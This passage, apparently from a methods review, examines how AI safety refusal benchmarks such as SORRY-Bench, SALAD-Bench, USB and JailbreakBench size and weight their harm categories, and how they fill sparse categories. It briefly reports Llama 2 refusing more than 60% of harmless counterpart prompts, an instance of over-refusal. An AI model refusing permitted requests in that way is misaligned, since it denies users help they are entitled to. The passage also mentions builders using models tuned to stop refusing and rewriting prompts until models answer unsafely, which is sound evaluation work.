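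This is the best available evidence that the category mix can change which of two real models scores as safer, but it covers only old models and four harms. The reversal also comes from replacing equal weights with extremely unequal ones, and merged datasets are rarely that uneven across broad harms. Nor does the result show that Llama 3 8B is actually safer, since weighting by frequency counts a request for erotica as heavily as a request for help with an attack.

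Safety rankings often change from one benchmark to another, but the category mix is not necessarily the cause. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that the safety rankings of small language models varied across benchmarks, including HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, but also within a benchmark, depending on how the researchers treated ambiguous responses. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a Llama model given further training on maths problems scored as less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench and more harmful on a subset of BeaverTails. The two test sets differ in categories, wording and difficulty. To isolate the effect of the mix, researchers would have to keep the prompts and responses fixed and change only the category weights.

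### When imbalance does little harm

A pooled average always lies between the model's lowest and highest category rates, so the category mix can change the score only slightly when those rates are close together. Llama 2 gave safe responses to at least 99.6% of the prompts in every ALERT category, so no reweighting could move its score by more than 0.4 percentage points. The mix also has little effect on the score of a model that complies with nearly everything. It matters most for models that refuse selectively, which includes most of the models people use.

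Reporting results by category removes much of the problem. Readers who see model A's 60% for self-harm next to its 5% for fraud will not be misled by the overall 9%, and they can apply other weights. But the result for a category with few prompts is still imprecise. If a model complies with five of the ten prompts in a category, a 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 24% to 76%.

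Category rates also depend on the judge, usually another language model, that decides whether a response is harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 wordings of a judge's instructions on six models' responses to HarmBench. For the 100 copyright prompts, the harmful rate varied by 39.6 percentage points depending on the wording. If a score averaged five categories equally, a change of that size in one category would move the score by about eight points, as much as many of the effects of imbalance described above. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks under all 12 wordings, and the changes in rank were mostly among models in the middle.

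A benchmark team can let others check how the category mix affects a score by publishing the result for every prompt. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that this should be the norm, and an accompanying archive holds more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 test items. With each prompt's category and outcome, a reader can compute either average, merge or split categories, and see whether a ranking changes.

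## How many prompts should each harm category get?

A team rebalancing a merged dataset has to choose how many prompts each category should have. It can set a quota (a fixed number), a floor (a minimum) or a cap (a maximum). Adding prompts to a category makes its compliance rate more precise and gives it more weight in the pooled average. The team can change the weights after the test, but that won't make the rate for a category with only ten prompts more precise. The right numbers depend on whether the team mainly wants equal coverage of harms, a match to real use, an emphasis on severe harms or precise rates.

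### Quotas, floors and caps in use

The simplest rule is an equal quota, such as SORRY-Bench's ten prompts per category. AIR-BENCH 2024 (Zeng et al.) does nearly the same on a larger scale, with five to ten base prompts for each of 314 risks.

Li and colleagues set a minimum of 200 questions per category for SALAD-Bench and state that every category meets it, but their own counts put about ten categories below it. The smallest, trade affairs, has 86. Roughly 400 more questions, or 2% of the dataset, would have brought them all up to 200. SALAD-Bench has no maximum, and theft has 964 questions, eleven times as many as trade affairs. The extra questions make the rate measured for theft more precise, but they also give theft eleven times the weight of trade affairs in a pooled average.

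A team can also set a quota for each pairing of a harm category with another attribute. For USB, a benchmark for models that accept images, Zheng and colleagues drew 60 items for each of the 244 pairings of a risk with a type of image-text combination. A few pairings had too few items, so the set has 14,126 items instead of 14,640. Each risk therefore has about the same mix of image-text types, which matters because the type strongly affects how often models comply. On public-safety risks, GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 13% of the items in which both image and text were risky, and to 74% of those in which each looked harmless alone.

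Without the crossed quota, a difference in the mix of item types could be mistaken for a difference between harms. Suppose GPT-4o has those same two compliance rates for each of two harms. If one harm has 50 openly risky items and 10 harmless-looking ones, its overall compliance rate will be about 23%. If the other has the reverse, its rate will be about 64%. The drawback is that a crossed quota with four combinations needs four times as many items as a quota of 60 per risk.

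Liu and colleagues chose an unequal mix for DT-Guard's training data. DT-Guard screens requests and replies, so it has to learn what to let through as well as what to block. They aimed for about 55% safe examples, 40% unsafe and 5% borderline, and ended up within a percentage point of each. Among nine types of risk, they limited the most common and kept sparse ones that they considered critical in deployment, such as politically sensitive content. In a later stage, they gave extra weight to examples that the model had misclassified in all three attempts.

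Most of this would be a bad idea in a test set. A training mix shapes the model, so a team has reason to add whatever the model gets wrong, but a test set full of one model's failures would make that model look worse than others. It is also unclear how much the mix helped DT-Guard, because the reported comparisons vary the labels and training stages but not the proportions.

### Equal coverage

The best argument for equal quotas is that there is no agreed way to weight harms. With equal quotas, a team doesn't have to defend saying that fraud matters three times as much as self-harm, and it measures every category about equally well. Users who disagree with equal weighting can drop categories or apply their own weights.

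But equal quotas, like the category average, depend on how the taxonomy divides each harm. SORRY-Bench's four domains get very different shares of the score:

| Domain | Categories | Share of the score | Share if domains counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes and other legal wrongs | 19 | 43% | 25% |
| Potentially inappropriate topics | 15 | 34% | 25% |
| Hate speech | 5 | 11% | 25% |
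| Potentially unqualified advice | 5 | 11% | 25% |

The last column is no more correct than the one before it, but the choice between them can change the result. Claude 2.1 complied with 23 of the 440 prompts, or 5.2%. According to Xie and colleagues, it refused almost everything about hate speech and crime, so nearly all of the 23 must have come from the other two domains. The average of the four domain rates would be about 4% if all 23 were about inappropriate topics, and about 12% if all were requests for advice.

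When every category gets the same number of prompts, splitting one in two nearly doubles its share of the score. SORRY-Bench has separate categories for hacking advice and malware code, with ten prompts each, but only one ten-prompt category for drugs, guns, bombs, and biological and nuclear weapons. Splitting that category into drugs and weapons, with ten prompts each, would raise their combined share from 2.3% (one category in 44) to 4.4% (two in 45), even if nobody had decided that they mattered more.

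The effect is larger in taxonomies that pair each item on one list with each item on another. Zeng and colleagues combine eight kinds of privacy violation with nine types of sensitive data to get 72 categories, and three discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics to get 60. Self-harm has only three categories: suicide, cutting and eating disorders. If every category got the same number of prompts, privacy and discrimination would make up 42% of the prompts and self-harm 1%. Averaging over the 45 mid-level categories instead would cut privacy's share from 23% to 4% and raise self-harm's from 1% to 2%.

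Equal quotas are still a reasonable choice, since any other scheme also needs weights and equal ones are easy to calculate. But calling a dataset "balanced" is misleading unless you specify the level of the taxonomy at which it is balanced. If a team publishes each domain's share of the dataset next to the score, readers can judge whether they agree with the weighting.

### Real-world frequency

A company that runs a chatbot may want to know how often its users receive harmful help. A dataset with equal quotas can't measure this directly, because users make some kinds of harmful request much more often than others. In the WildChat conversations, for example, sexual content accounts for 86% of the combined frequency of the four harms measured, and self-harm for only 0.7%. In 100,000 harmful requests with this mix, lowering compliance by ten percentage points in each category would prevent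 about 8,600 harmful replies on sexual content and about 73 on self-harm.

However, frequency is a poor guide to how many prompts to write. A test of 1,000 prompts in these proportions would have 856 on sexual content and seven on self-harm, too few to distinguish a model that usually refuses from one that often complies. A very rare but catastrophic harm would probably get no prompts.

The frequencies also differ between products. *AILuminate* reports a grade for each hazard partly because different deployments may have different hazard profiles. A homework helper and a companion app presumably receive very different requests, so a benchmark built to match one would misrepresent the other. Even for a single product, the mix will probably shift as users learn what the model refuses. Frequencies are therefore more useful as weights than as prompt counts, because a team can update the weights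 when the requests change.

### Severity of harm

A benchmark that counts help with a nerve agent the same as help with a misleading advertisement gives a distorted picture of danger. The obvious remedy is to write more prompts for the worse harms, which makes sense apart from its effect on the overall score. People will tolerate fewer failures when the harm is worse, and it takes more prompts to check that a failure rate is that low.

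To have a 95% chance of catching a model complying at least once, a team needs 29 prompts if the model complies with 10% of the requests in a category, and 299 if it complies with 1%. A team that would tolerate a 10% rate for misleading advertisements but wants to rule out a 1% rate for nerve agents has good reason to write about ten times as many prompts about nerve agents.

Category quotas are a crude way to express severity in a score, though. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which proposes a severity scale for AI agents that use tools, calls category and severity "orthogonal". In its example, a privacy harm can be either a draft that the user can still delete or a disclosure that nobody can take back. Adding more privacy prompts would give more weight to both, regardless of severity.

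Rating each prompt for severity avoids this problem. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that accept images, used GPT-4o to score the intent behind its samples from 0 to 10 by how bad the consequences would be. About 23% of the samples were rated minor, 46% moderate and 31% severe. A builder could set quotas for these severity bands within each category, but would then be relying on a model's judgement of severity.

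The ratings can also go into the score, with no change to the number of prompts. *SciHazard* (2026), which covers scientific risks, calculates the harmfulness of a response as

S = H·R·(E + N)/8

H is the severity of the request, from 1 (mildest) to 5 (gravest). R is 0 if the model refuses and 1 otherwise. E rates how usable the answer is, and N rates how much new risk it adds, each from 1 to 4. The formula treats the least possible help with a level-5 request, which scores 1.25, as worse than the fullest possible help with a level-1 request, which scores 1.

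Reasonable people may disagree with that ordering, and no standard set of severity weights exists to settle the matter. SciHazard's weights run from 1 to 5. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models withhold medical help that a patient needs, weights its scenarios from 1 to 4 by clinical stakes. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice, uses 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe harm. It chose those numbers after searching for weights that kept the ranking of models stable. A stable ranking is useful, but it doesn't show that one severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones.

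IatroBench handles the uncertainty sensibly by checking its results with and without the weights, and three of its main hypotheses hold either way. Readers need to know if a result depends on the weights.

A single rating can also combine severity and likelihood. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper on safety training, grades responses this way on a four-level scale. A response with a severe worst case can still rate as negligible if the harm is extremely unlikely. This is closer to what most people mean by risk, but the grader has to estimate a probability that nobody has measured.

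### Statistical precision

A good way to express the precision of a category's compliance rate is the 95% Wilson interval, which for an observed rate p on n prompts runs between

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. The calculation treats the prompts as independent draws from all the requests that might belong in the category. For the dataset sizes described above, it gives:

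| Prompts | Example | Interval if the model complies with half | Interval if it refuses all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One SORRY-Bench category | 24% to 76% | 0% to 28% |
| 60 | One USB pairing | 38% to 62% | 0% to 6% |
| 200 | SALAD-Bench's stated floor | 43% to 57% | 0% to 2% |
| 964 | Theft in SALAD-Bench | 47% to 53% | 0% to 0.4% |

A minimum of around 200 prompts per category would limit the margin of error to about seven percentage points, which is small enough to compare categories that differ substantially. Halving that margin would take about four times as many prompts.

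The textbook interval, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), is unsuitable for small categories. If a model refuses all ten prompts, this interval has zero width, which implies certainty that the model never complies. But a model that complies 10% of the time would still refuse all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated many small evaluations with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses the Wilson interval for yes/no results.

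Small categories can also create apparent differences where there are none. SORRY-Bench has 44 categories of ten prompts each. If a model had a 10% chance of complying with each prompt, it would on average score 0% in about 15 categories and 30% or more in about three. A reader might conclude that the model was flawless on some harms and weak on others. Ten prompts per category are enough for an overall score and for spotting very large differences, but not for ranking a model's weaknesses.

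Raising SORRY-Bench to 200 prompts per category would take 8,800 prompts in total. Xie and colleagues already made that many variants by rewriting each of the 440 requests in 20 ways, such as in slang or in another language. The variants help show how wording affects refusal, but they can't replace new requests, because a model that refuses one version is more likely to refuse the others. If the correlation between versions were 0.5 (an invented figure), 200 prompts made from ten requests would provide only about as much information as 19 independent ones. The minimum for each category should therefore count distinct requests.

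With a fixed number of prompts, the average across categories is most precise when each category's count is proportional to √(c(1 − c)), where c is the model's compliance rate in that category. A category with a 50% rate would then get about 2.3 times as many prompts as one with a 5% rate. But the rates differ between models, and the builder doesn't know them in advance. Equal numbers are therefore a sensible default for a benchmark that will test many models, including some that don't exist yet.

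### Reweighting instead of adding prompts

A team can also reweight its existing prompts. If category k has n_k prompts and should make up a share t_k of the score, each of its prompts gets the weight t_k/n_k. With equal shares, the score is the average of the category scores. Reweighting requires no new prompts and discards no data, but it makes the score less precise because a few prompts get much of the total weight.

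The effective sample size, a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, measures the loss:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Here w is the weight of each prompt, and n_eff is the number of equally weighted prompts that would give about the same precision. Consider again the pool with 700 prompts on fraud, 250 on violence and 50 on self-harm. For equal category weights, the formula becomes

n_eff = 3² / (1/700 + 1/250 + 1/50) ≈ 354

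The 1,000 prompts therefore give about as precise an estimate as a balanced set of 354, with 118 per category. The formula is approximate because it assumes that responses vary equally in every category. For the model that complied with 5%, 10% and 60% of the prompts in these categories, it gives a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, close to the exact value of 2.4.

Reweighting is still better than capping every category at 50, which would leave only 150 prompts. A cap makes sense if running or grading the prompts is expensive, or in training data, where the common categories might otherwise dominate what the model learns. If a team can run the full test, a cap mostly discards information.

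New prompts raise the effective size much more if they go to the smallest category. Adding 200 self-harm prompts would raise it from 354 to about 955, while adding 200 fraud prompts would raise it to only 358. If self-harm stays at 50 prompts, the effective size can't reach 450, however many prompts the other two categories have.

With the same method, a team can use equal quotas to estimate how a model behaves in real use. Suppose it writes 250 prompts for each of the four harms in the WildChat figures, then weights the results by how often each harm occurs there. The 1,000 prompts then give about the same precision as 335 written in WildChat's proportions. If the model complies with 20% of the requests in every category, the standard error is 2.2 points, compared with 1.3 for 1,000 prompts in WildChat's proportions. But the team has 250 self-harm prompts instead of seven, and it can reuse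 the test for a product with a different mix of harms. For most benchmarks, the larger error seems acceptable. That supports setting a minimum number of distinct requests for every category, with a higher minimum for the gravest harms, and choosing and publishing the weights separately.

Reweighting can't help an empty category, because it has no responses to weight. It also magnifies grading mistakes in small categories. In the pool of 1,000, one wrongly graded self-harm response shifts the category average by 0.67 points, while one wrongly graded fraud response shifts it by 0.05.

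Reweighting also cannot add variety to a narrow category. If all 50 self-harm prompts concerned eating disorders, raising their weight from 5% to a third would make the score depend more on eating disorders without measuring how the model responds to requests about suicide. The effective sample size would be 354 however varied the prompts were, because the formula uses only the weights.

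## How do researchers fill sparse categories by hand?

SORRY-Bench is the best-documented case of people writing new prompts by hand to fill empty and narrow categories. Nine graduate students and scholars from Xie and colleagues' research group collected ten prompts per category. Each person covered about five categories, or roughly 50 prompts.

The collectors first had 30 minutes of training on what makes a prompt acceptable. They then went through the 3,656 sorted prompts from earlier datasets, picked those that met the rules, and edited them where necessary. If a category still had fewer than ten prompts, its collector wrote the rest, either unaided or with a search engine or an AI assistant.

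"Hand-written" therefore means that a person was responsible for each prompt, though a model may have supplied some of the words. Xie and colleagues don't say how often this happened. One practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also built datasets by combining human-written and model-written prompts.

The bank held more than eight prompts for every one needed in the benchmark. But most of the final prompts are new, and only a small portion are rewritten from the sources, according to the *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (about one in six closely resembles an earlier prompt). Xie and colleagues explain that many categories had too few prompts left after quality filtering and deduplication.

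### The acceptance rules

Xie and colleagues required each prompt to be specific. This rule excludes a bare request to write something explicit but allows one that describes a particular scene. They wanted prompts like the ones people write, but real users are often vague, so the rule may make the prompts more detailed than typical requests.

The ten prompts in a category also had to vary in theme and length. Ten requests about shoplifting would not meet this rule for property crime, even if each was acceptable on its own. A collector can only apply the rule by looking at all ten together, which is a good reason to give a whole category to one person.

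Xie and colleagues also required each prompt to have a clear unsafe intention, to keep out prompts that a model could answer harmlessly. For example, they excluded a question about why humanity should not be eliminated, because a model can answer it by explaining the value of human life.

This rule is hard to apply to the advice categories. Xie and colleagues' published example for medical advice asks how to lower high blood pressure quickly, and their example for legal advice asks for help with a lease. Neither shows an unsafe intention. The worry is presumably that a model isn't qualified to give such advice, but many people would consider a careful answer harmless, which probably helps explain why models complied with most requests for legal advice.

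Finally, prompts had to be grammatical and phrased as commands. This rule excludes questions, slang and misspellings, which Xie and colleagues produced separately as variants of each prompt. Phrasing can affect refusal, so using one form makes it easier to compare refusals across harms. But the collectors did not follow the rule strictly. The published example for sexually explicit content is ungrammatical and reads like a message from a real chat.

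### One collector per category

When one person writes all the prompts for a category, nobody can separate that person's habits from the category. Suppose models comply with 60% of the prompts about environmental crime and 20% of those about financial crime. Models may be more lenient about the environment, or the first collector may have written milder requests. The published example for dangerous machinery is a question about how to bypass a safety device in secret, while the one for legal advice is an ordinary request from a homeowner. The categories may really differ in this way, or the collectors may just have had different ideas of what a harmful request for advice looks like.

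Writers leave recognizable traces in their text. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets of questions and sentence pairs in which a few crowdworkers had written most of the items. They trained a model to guess the writer from the text alone. For the five most productive writers in one dataset, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but in the largest dataset its scores stayed below 0.5. *Cascading Biases* (2022) found that most crowdworkers take mental shortcuts at least some of the time when they write test items. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a model that wrote prompts as different characters used vocabulary typical of each.

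Geva and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of writers' habits from the difficulty of their questions. They moved some of one writer's questions from the test set to the training set. If the questions were simply hard, accuracy on the writer's remaining questions should have changed little. In two of the three datasets, it rose by 10 to 20 percentage points, which suggests that the model had mainly been unfamiliar with the writer's language. In the third, it barely changed.

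These datasets are unrelated to safety, so they don't measure how much a collector's habits affect refusal. A hypothetical example shows when the effect would matter. Suppose a change of collector typically shifts a category's compliance rate by 10 points, and the true rate is around 50%. With ten prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives a standard error of about 16 points, and the collector raises it only to 19. With 200 prompts from one collector, the choice of prompts contributes only 3.5 points, but the total error is still more than 10. If five people shared the 200 prompts, the total would fall to about 6.

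Collector effects are therefore a minor problem for SORRY-Bench at its present size, but they would become a major one if the same nine people expanded it. They matter less for comparing models than for comparing harms, because every model answers the same prompts. They are probably strongest in the categories that were sparse to begin with, where most of the ten prompts come from one collector. In categories where the bank had plenty of good prompts, the ten can come from many different writers.

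Several collectors could share each category without increasing the total number of prompts. If five collectors each wrote two of a category's ten prompts, each of the nine collectors would work on about 24 categories instead of five. They would have to learn many more definitions, and somebody would have to check that the five collectors sharing a category hadn't all written about the same thing.

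### HEx-PHI and JailbreakBench

SORRY-Bench's paper describes two older benchmarks that filled equal quotas in different ways. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) introduced one of them, HEx-PHI, which has a quota of 30 prompts for each of 11 categories taken from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. Its builders searched by hand through conversations in which people had tried to get harmful replies from a model. Because the conversations ran over several turns, the builders edited the requests to call for the harmful material in the first reply, for instance by adding a demand for step-by-step instructions.

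HEx-PHI's builders then added prompts from AdvBench and had several models, including a version of GPT-3.5 that no longer refused harmful requests, generate more until each category had 30. The builders don't report how many prompts came from each source. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) still used HEx-PHI's 330 prompts to evaluate safety.

In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) based their ten categories on OpenAI's policies and wrote just over half of the requests themselves. Existing datasets had many requests about malware and hacking but far fewer about government decision-making. They required every request to be unique and possible to fulfil in text, because many older datasets contained duplicates and requests that no model could carry out.

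Chao and colleagues also wrote a harmless counterpart on the same topic for each request. For a request to plan a fake charity, the counterpart asks about businesses that have misused donations. The counterparts help show whether a model complies with few harmful requests because it recognizes harm or because it avoids the whole topic. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the counterparts, while another model, Vicuna, refused 9%.

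| | HEx-PHI | JailbreakBench | SORRY-Bench (2025 revision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 11 | 10 | 44 |
| Prompts per category | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Sourced prompts | Number not given | 45 of 100 | "A small portion" |
| Who made the new prompts | Models, with selection by the builders | The builders | Nine collectors, with AI help allowed |
| Record of sources | For the set as a whole | For each prompt | For the set as a whole |

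All three datasets could be called hand-curated, but the human contribution differs a lot. For HEx-PHI, people mostly searched for prompts and edited them, and models supplied those still missing. For SORRY-Bench, people were supposed to fill the gaps themselves but could ask a model for help.

### A full category can still be unsound

SORRY-Bench originally had 450 prompts, ten in each of 45 categories. One category, Impersonation, covered impersonating a person or organization without consent. Xie and colleagues removed it in March 2025 because of its ambiguous definition and high compliance.

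Impersonation is an ambiguous category. It could include a parody of a politician's speech, an email in a colleague's name and a fake message from a bank. The parody is usually harmless, and the bank message already belongs under fraud. The acceptance rules don't solve this problem, because they apply to the prompts and don't test whether the category makes sense.

The other reason for the removal, that models complied with most of the requests, is weaker on its own. Models also complied with most requests for legal advice and religious promotion, and those categories stayed. Dropping a category because models comply makes their scores look better, and the benchmark can't then be used to detect a later change in their behaviour.

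In 2023, HEx-PHI left out legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions because OpenAI's models mostly complied with such requests, although OpenAI's policy restricted them. Gemini 1.5 Flash later refused every request for legal advice in SORRY-Bench, a result HEx-PHI could not have shown without that category. JailbreakBench kept categories for both expert advice and government decisions.

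High compliance may still be a useful warning sign. If an ambiguous definition lets in harmless prompts, models are right to comply with them, so Xie and colleagues' two reasons may describe the same problem. A builder could check by giving the unlabeled prompts to people who hadn't written them and asking which category each belongs to and whether it is harmful. Xie and colleagues describe no such check for the prompts, but they did something similar for the models' replies. Six of them judged the same 100 replies, and their average agreement was 90.5% on a measure that corrects for chance.

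Removing a category also creates a problem because the old version stays in circulation. A Stanford database of test results still lists the 450-prompt version of the benchmark by Xie and colleagues. Removing impersonation, which was number 12, renumbered the 33 categories after it. Number 13, for example, was system intrusion and is now malware. Anyone who combines old and new results by category number will mislabel three-quarters of the shared categories.

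### Costs and limits

People can notice that a set of prompts is missing a theme and write new prompts on it. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) cites earlier research that calls human input indispensable because automated methods lack creativity and coverage. Models have improved a lot since then, so this judgement may no longer hold.

Labour limits how many prompts researchers can collect by hand. Xie and colleagues report spending about 50 hours labelling some 7,000 replies, but give no figure for collecting the prompts. If each prompt took 15 minutes (an invented figure), 440 prompts would take 110 hours. Collecting 200 per category, or 8,800 in total, would take 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work. At the original workload of about 50 prompts each, that would require around 180 collectors.

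A small group also brings a narrow range of experience. The published example for legal advice concerns a house in New Jersey, where most of Xie and colleagues worked at Princeton University. That may be a coincidence, but nine people from one research group will probably know American law and politics better than any other country's. Some projects may benefit from recruiting more widely, as the organizers of a public challenge called Adversarial Nibbler did to find weaknesses in image generators.

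Prompts about specialist harms are even harder to write, because few computer scientists know what a competent offender would ask about insider trading, illegal logging or biological weapons, all of which SORRY-Bench covers. A model might refuse an amateur's crude request but help with an expert's more technical one. A collector can look up details or ask a model for them, but may be unable to tell whether the result is realistic. Experts could write better prompts, but a realistic prompt about weapons may itself contain information that should stay private. The HEx-PHI prompts were initially shared only with selected researchers for fear of misuse.

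The work can also be distressing. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares red-teamers to content moderators, whose repeated exposure to disturbing material is known to affect their mental health. Red-teamers face an additional strain because they play roles and help create the material. Someone who only writes prompts doesn't have to read the replies, so the exposure is probably milder. Still, under SORRY-Bench's procedure, one person had to collect all ten prompts about crimes against children. Dividing them among five people would reduce the burden on that person but expose four more to the subject.

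Poor records are an easier problem to fix. Wang and colleagues list HEx-PHI, one of the sources of STAR-1, as "Human-written" by its creators, but HEx-PHI's creators took many of the prompts from earlier datasets and had models generate others. Anyone using that label to compare human-written and model-written prompts would put some of them in the wrong group.

JailbreakBench avoids this with a single column for the source of each prompt. A procedure like SORRY-Bench's would also require recording whether the collector edited the prompt, whether a model helped, and which collector was responsible (a code number would do). If several people had worked on each category, readers could then check whether one collector's prompts drew more compliance than the others'.

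## How do researchers fill sparse categories with model-generated prompts?

Language models write prompts much faster than people do, and they wrote most of the prompts in some large merged datasets, including 72% of the base questions in SALAD-Bench and more than 60% of the items in USB. Researchers can therefore fill quotas quickly, but they spend their time checking prompts instead of writing them. A model asked for a hundred harmful requests will usually return some that are repetitive, harmless or about a different harm.

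### The generation pipeline

Most teams follow roughly the same steps. They sort the sourced prompts into categories and list those that fall short of the target. They then give a model the name of a sparse category, often with a definition or a narrower topic, and ask for a batch of candidate prompts. Software removes candidates that are too similar to one another or to existing prompts, and a classifier removes those that look harmless. People or other models check that each remaining candidate belongs in its category. The team accepts the candidates that pass, and some teams send those that fail back to a model for revision.

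Every step loses candidates, so a team has to request more than it needs. If category k has n_k sourced prompts, the target is T, and a fraction y_k of requests produces a prompt that passes every check, the team should make about

(T − n_k) / y_k

requests. The fraction y_k is the product of the success rates at each step.

Suppose the target is 200 prompts per category, and theft and labour issues each have 50 sourced prompts, so each needs 150 more (all the numbers are invented). For theft, the model fulfils 95% of the requests, 80% of the results are new, 90% of those are harmful enough, and 95% of those fit the category. About 65% of requests produce a usable prompt, so the team needs about 230 requests. For labour issues, the first two rates are the same, but only 30% of the new prompts are harmful enough, and 70% of those fit the category. About 16% of requests produce a usable prompt,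 so the team needs about 940 requests.

If the team made 230 requests for each category, it would end up with 200 prompts on theft but only 87 on labour issues. Making the same number of requests for each category can therefore produce an unbalanced dataset. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) ran this risk by starting with 100 generated questions in each of ten categories and keeping only those on which two annotators agreed. The formula is also optimistic for large gaps, because a model tends to repeat itself as it writes more about one topic.

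### SALAD-Bench

For SALAD-Bench, published in 2024, Li and colleagues used a specially tuned version of GPT-3.5, because the ordinary version tended to refuse to write harmful questions. After removing duplicates, they discarded questions whose harmfulness score, given by a separate model, was below a fixed threshold. The labelling rule, under which three models had to agree on each public question's category, is strict, but two of the three, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, came from the same company and may well have made the same mistakes. (An appendix suggests that the generated questions went through the same vote.)

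SALAD-Bench had four of its authors check 458 questions by hand. They agreed with 94.3% of the category labels and judged 96.7% of the questions to be unsafe. If the sample was representative, the base set contains about 1,200 mislabelled questions and about 700 harmless ones, which is a tolerable error rate for a dataset of this size.

The check is less informative about the sparse categories. The sample roughly kept the dataset's proportions, so it would have included about 21 questions on theft and only two on trade affairs. The checkers also saw the assigned category and judged whether it was accurate, which probably produces more agreement than asking them to choose a category themselves. Li and colleagues don't report the results separately for generated and public questions.

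The paper also doesn't report how many questions each category had before generation, so readers can't tell how much the generated questions evened out the category sizes. The final counts are moderately even. About 70% of the 66 categories have between 200 and 400 questions, and the standard deviation of the category sizes is about half their mean.

Divided equally, the 15,433 generated questions would have given every category about 234, enough to meet the stated minimum of 200 without any public questions. Yet about ten categories, such as trade affairs and government secrets, fall below the minimum. Either the model wrote too few questions for these categories or the filters removed too many. The filters are a plausible cause, since a scoring model would probably rate a question about trade rules as less harmful than one about theft. Counts of the questions requested and rejected in each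 category would show which explanation is right.

### USB

When Zheng and colleagues built USB, some pairings of a risk with an image-text combination had too few items. They listed the risks affected and had two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, write short scenarios for them. Their procedure was to generate 100 scenarios per risk, each naming a specific object or situation.

Gemini turned each scenario into an image description and a harmful question, and an image generator produced the image. Gemini also wrote a harmless-looking question for the same image, so one scenario could supply items for two cells of the grid. Risky images are hard to generate, so Zheng and colleagues always tried to produce them and labelled the results afterwards.

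They then put each new item through a ten-model test like the one for sourced items. If all ten models answered safely, the team had Gemini rewrite the question rather than discard it. In a trial on an older benchmark, many items that had previously drawn no unsafe answers did so after being rewritten.

People had a larger role in the final check than for SALAD-Bench. Models suggested labels, two annotators independently reviewed every item, and a third settled disagreements. Zheng and colleagues chose 50 annotators from 200 candidates, requiring scores above 95% on screening tests, and had them explain their decisions in writing.

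Zheng and colleagues raised coverage to 98.3%, or 240 of the 244 cells. This is a much clearer success than SALAD-Bench's, partly because they started from a list of gaps and reported coverage before and after. However, their grid excludes attacks on national leaders, territorial disputes and topics whose risk changes over time.

USB also contains more generated items than its 98 thin cells needed. Filling each of those cells with 60 generated items would have taken 5,880, or 42% of the main set, but more than 60% of the main set is generated. At least 2,600 generated items are therefore in cells that already had more than 20 sourced ones. Some of those cells needed more items to reach 60, but Zheng and colleagues drew at random from a combined pool of sourced and generated items, so generated items may also have displaced usable sourced ones. A team that wants to keep as many sourced prompts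 as possible should select those first and generate only enough to fill the remaining places.

Another concern is that the same models were used for several tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote and revised questions and was also one of the models tested. GPT-4o wrote scenarios, was tested, and judged every model's answers. This may not have changed the results much, but a model could respond differently to its own phrasing than to phrasing from another source. Using separate models would have removed this doubt.

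### Templates, paraphrases and topic trees

A model given only a category name tends to repeat the same few ideas. Dataset builders have tried several ways to get more variety, with and without a model.

Templates are the simplest method. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes how experts wrote 725 sentence fragments, each naming a harmful activity or viewpoint. Inserting these into 32 templates, such as a request for advice or a statement of intent, produced 43,090 prompts. The researchers considered using AI to write prompts but wrote them by hand for this version to keep the coverage consistent.

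Each of the seven hazard categories had between 90 and 120 fragments, but the templates turned these into an unbalanced set of prompts. Hate had 27,250 prompts (63%), while suicide and self-harm had 1,810 (4%). Some hate templates had an extra slot for the name of a group, so a fragment about hate produced about 270 prompts on average, compared with 20 for a fragment about self-harm. The imbalance did little damage to the benchmark's overall grade, which combined separate scores for each hazard, but it would carry over to any dataset that pooled the prompts. Vidgen and colleagues call the method "highly scalable" but say it "lacks diversity".

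For ALERT, Tedeschi and colleagues sorted about 10,000 prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming data into 32 categories, but some categories had only a few. To bring every category to at least 100, they filled templates with words from prepared lists and had a model paraphrase the results. This added about 5,000 prompts. Raising all 32 categories from zero to 100 would have taken only 3,200, so some categories must have received more than they needed to reach the minimum.

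Paraphrasing makes prompts look more varied than they are. One of ALERT's templates is a request for help evading taxes, with a slot for the state. Fifty paraphrased versions, one for each American state, would still test little more than one request. Rewriting can also make a prompt less harmful. When models rewrote 200 harmful forum posts for *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, a moderation tool classified only 184 of the rewritten posts as still harmful.

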